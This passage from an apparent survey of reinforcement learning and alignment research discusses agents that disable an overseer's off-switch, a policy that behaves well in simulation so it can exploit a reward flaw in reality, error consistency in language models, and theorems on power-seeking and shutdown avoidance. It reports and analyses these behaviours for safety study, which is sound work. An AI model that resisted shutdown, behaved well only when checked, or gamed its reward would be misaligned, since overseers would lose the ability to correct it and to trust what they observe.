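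Algorithms that converge can still learn different behaviour when the environment violates the usual assumptions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study an overseer who sometimes replaces the policy's chosen action. They compare Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of the whole policy and favours those with a high total reward. Without an overseer, the objectives of all these algorithms have the same solutions.

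Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, but in half of all episodes an overseer switches it off before it gets there. The robot can first disable the switch, which reduces its reward by 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, as if the robot were always free to take it. It learns a value of 10 for going straight to the goal and 8 for disabling the switch first, so the robot leaves the switch alone. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually carries out next, including any forced stop. It learns an average value of 5 for going straight and 8 for disabling the switch, so the robot disables it. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action that the policy would have chosen, which leads to the same behaviour as Q-learning.

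The algorithms made the same choices in Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment. In another experiment, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. The Q-learning agent drank it and the empirical Sarsa agent did not. An agent that ignores changes to its own actions is easy to interrupt, but also careless about damage to itself.

In their most revealing task, an agent chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, an overseer first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent goes to the place it did not choose. The choices below were the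 same in all 100 training runs for each algorithm, and the average rewards follow from these rules if we ignore discounting.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, overseer aborts | 0.6 |
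| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward. This policy behaves well in simulation, which lets it exploit the flaw in reality and makes it harder to correct than the policies found by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt consider those two algorithms arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

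### Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

An observer who assumed that the Q-learning agent was maximising its return would have to conclude that it liked being stopped. But aborting has the lowest value in the agent's own estimates, which fit a world without an overseer. The observer's mistake was to assume that an agent's behaviour shows what it values.

Inverse reinforcement learning always needs such a link. Skalse (2025) calls it a behavioural model in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an observer who does not know the rewards watches the delivery robot at its junction 100 times, and the robot turns left towards the shelf 90 times.

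| Assumption about the robot | Inferred returns of the two routes |
|---|---|
| It always acts optimally | Equal, since it uses both |
| It chooses each route with probability proportional to e^(return) | The shelf is better by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |
| It has the same randomness but prefers low returns | The ward is better by 2.2 |
| It repeats whatever it happened to learn first | Unknown |

The true returns are 4 for the shelf and 9 for the ward. More observations of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often the robot turns left but would not show which assumption is right.

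Most methods assume some form of noisy optimality, as in the second row. Skalse points out that human behaviour differs measurably from data simulated under such assumptions. Researchers can improve the model with findings from psychology or learn it from data, but they can't realistically remove every error. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what the reward is used for. A wrong reward is harmless for copying the robot as long as it reproduces the left turns, but it could lead to a wrong prediction of what the robot would do in a building without a shelf.

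Experiments can distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal better than passive observation can. For example, designers could start the robot at the door. If it pushes through to the ward, it can complete the delivery from there, and the problem is its choice at the junction. If it turns back, a short period of training from the door would show whether it had only lacked practice. An agent shows evidence of a wrong goal when it uses its skill for something other than the task, as the CoinRun agent did when it avoided every obstacle and then ran past the coin.

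### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeating the same task many times gives another kind of evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by making the same mistake each time or by doing something different each time. They usually sample a fixed model at least 30 times on each task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

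Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors average out to zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

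Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made less incoherent errors on easy questions and more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

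They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, error-incoherence, does not cleanly separate the two. If a model passes a software test with probability p, its mean squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 even if every failure is the same deliberate sabotage, and a model that always fails scores 0 even if it fails in a new way each time.

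This arithmetic does not explain the main result, since accuracy fell on questions that needed longer reasoning and was about the same in longer and shorter attempts. It does make comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, describes a model with a tiny variance and a much smaller bias. Nearly all its error counts as incoherent, but this does not show whether it would pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also objects that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong aim.

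In a reply to the critique, someone who appears to be one of the researchers accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion, suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and concedes that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

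Consistent error does not prove a wrong goal either. The delivery robot that always goes to the shelf has an error-incoherence of 0, yet its reward was correct and it never learned to push through the door. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by splitting bias again, into the policy's average departure from the training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. The second part resembles the reward term in the first section's identity, while variance and the first part belong to the term for missing the optimum. They believe their tasks had no meaningful errors in the objective, but they worry that such errors, where they exist, will dominate as models improve and the other parts shrink.

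The split between bias and variance has a practical use. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini runs, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs while the bias stayed the same. If averaging removes most of a policy's regret, the policy already contains a better answer than it usually gives. Averaging works for exam questions but rarely for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

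### Arguments that assume optimal policies

Some arguments about advanced AI start from agents that are optimal by definition, such as AIXI, which explicitly maximises expected reward under its prior. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI.

The best-known theorems of this kind concern power-seeking, which here means keeping options open. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, and the four outcomes receive rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in random order. An optimal policy switches the robot off only if that outcome received the 3, so it stays on in 75% of cases. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves general results of this form for environments with suitable symmetries.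 The results concern how many of the possible reward functions make keeping options open optimal. They do not show that the rewards designers choose behave like randomly chosen ones, and a designer could always give switching off the highest reward.

How much of this depends on optimality? The same four outcomes give a partial answer.

| How the policy chooses | Share of cases in which it stays on |
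|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 75% |
| Picks two outcomes at random and takes the better one | 75% |
| Takes the worst outcome | 75% |
| Tries "on" or "off" with equal probability, then repeats it forever | 50% |

The first three rules respond to the rewards without favouring any outcome in advance, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely when the rewards are in random order. Three of those outcomes require staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems to such rules. It shows that decision rules tend to seek power if a change of reward can redirect them, and that many rules far from optimal have this property. The last rule lacks it because its first random action determines the outcome. A learner that commits too early resembles this rule, so the extension applies to trained policies only to the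 extent that training can still redirect them.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address training more directly. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a new choice about shutdown. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The goal no longer has to be reward itself, but it must be one the agent still pursues in new situations, and the delivery robot, with its table of two probabilities, has no such goal.

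Falling short of the optimum could also make power-seeking more likely. Elliott and colleagues suggest that when an agent trains on many environments, the best policy might recognise each one and tailor its behaviour to it. Gathering resources or control could be useful in most of them, and simpler for a network to represent than many tailored policies. Training might then settle on gathering resources everywhere, even though this earns less reward. They present this as a possible consequence of their theory and did not test it.

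Alignment guarantees have a similar weakness. According to Elliott and colleagues, such guarantees, where any exist, assume that training comes close enough to a safe optimal policy. How close is enough depends on which failures account for the remaining regret. If a disaster lowers an episode's return by 1, a policy with a regret of 0.01 can cause one disaster in every 100 episodes. If the designers raise the penalty to 100, the same regret allows at most one in 10,000, but the learner then encounters so few disasters that it may have trouble learning to avoid them.

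Under the trade-off between regret and complexity that Elliott and colleagues derive, a policy that exceeds the permitted regret can still be favoured over the safe one if it is much simpler. After a million episodes with a permitted regret of 0.01, its complexity would have to be about 724 lower, more than twice the difference between the drifting and cheese policies in the grid. Larger networks could have greater differences, and the formula's predictions of timing were already unreliable in the grid, so it cannot guarantee that a given amount of training is enough. Designers who want to rely on such a guarantee would have to measure the regret itself, which requires knowing the best achievable return.
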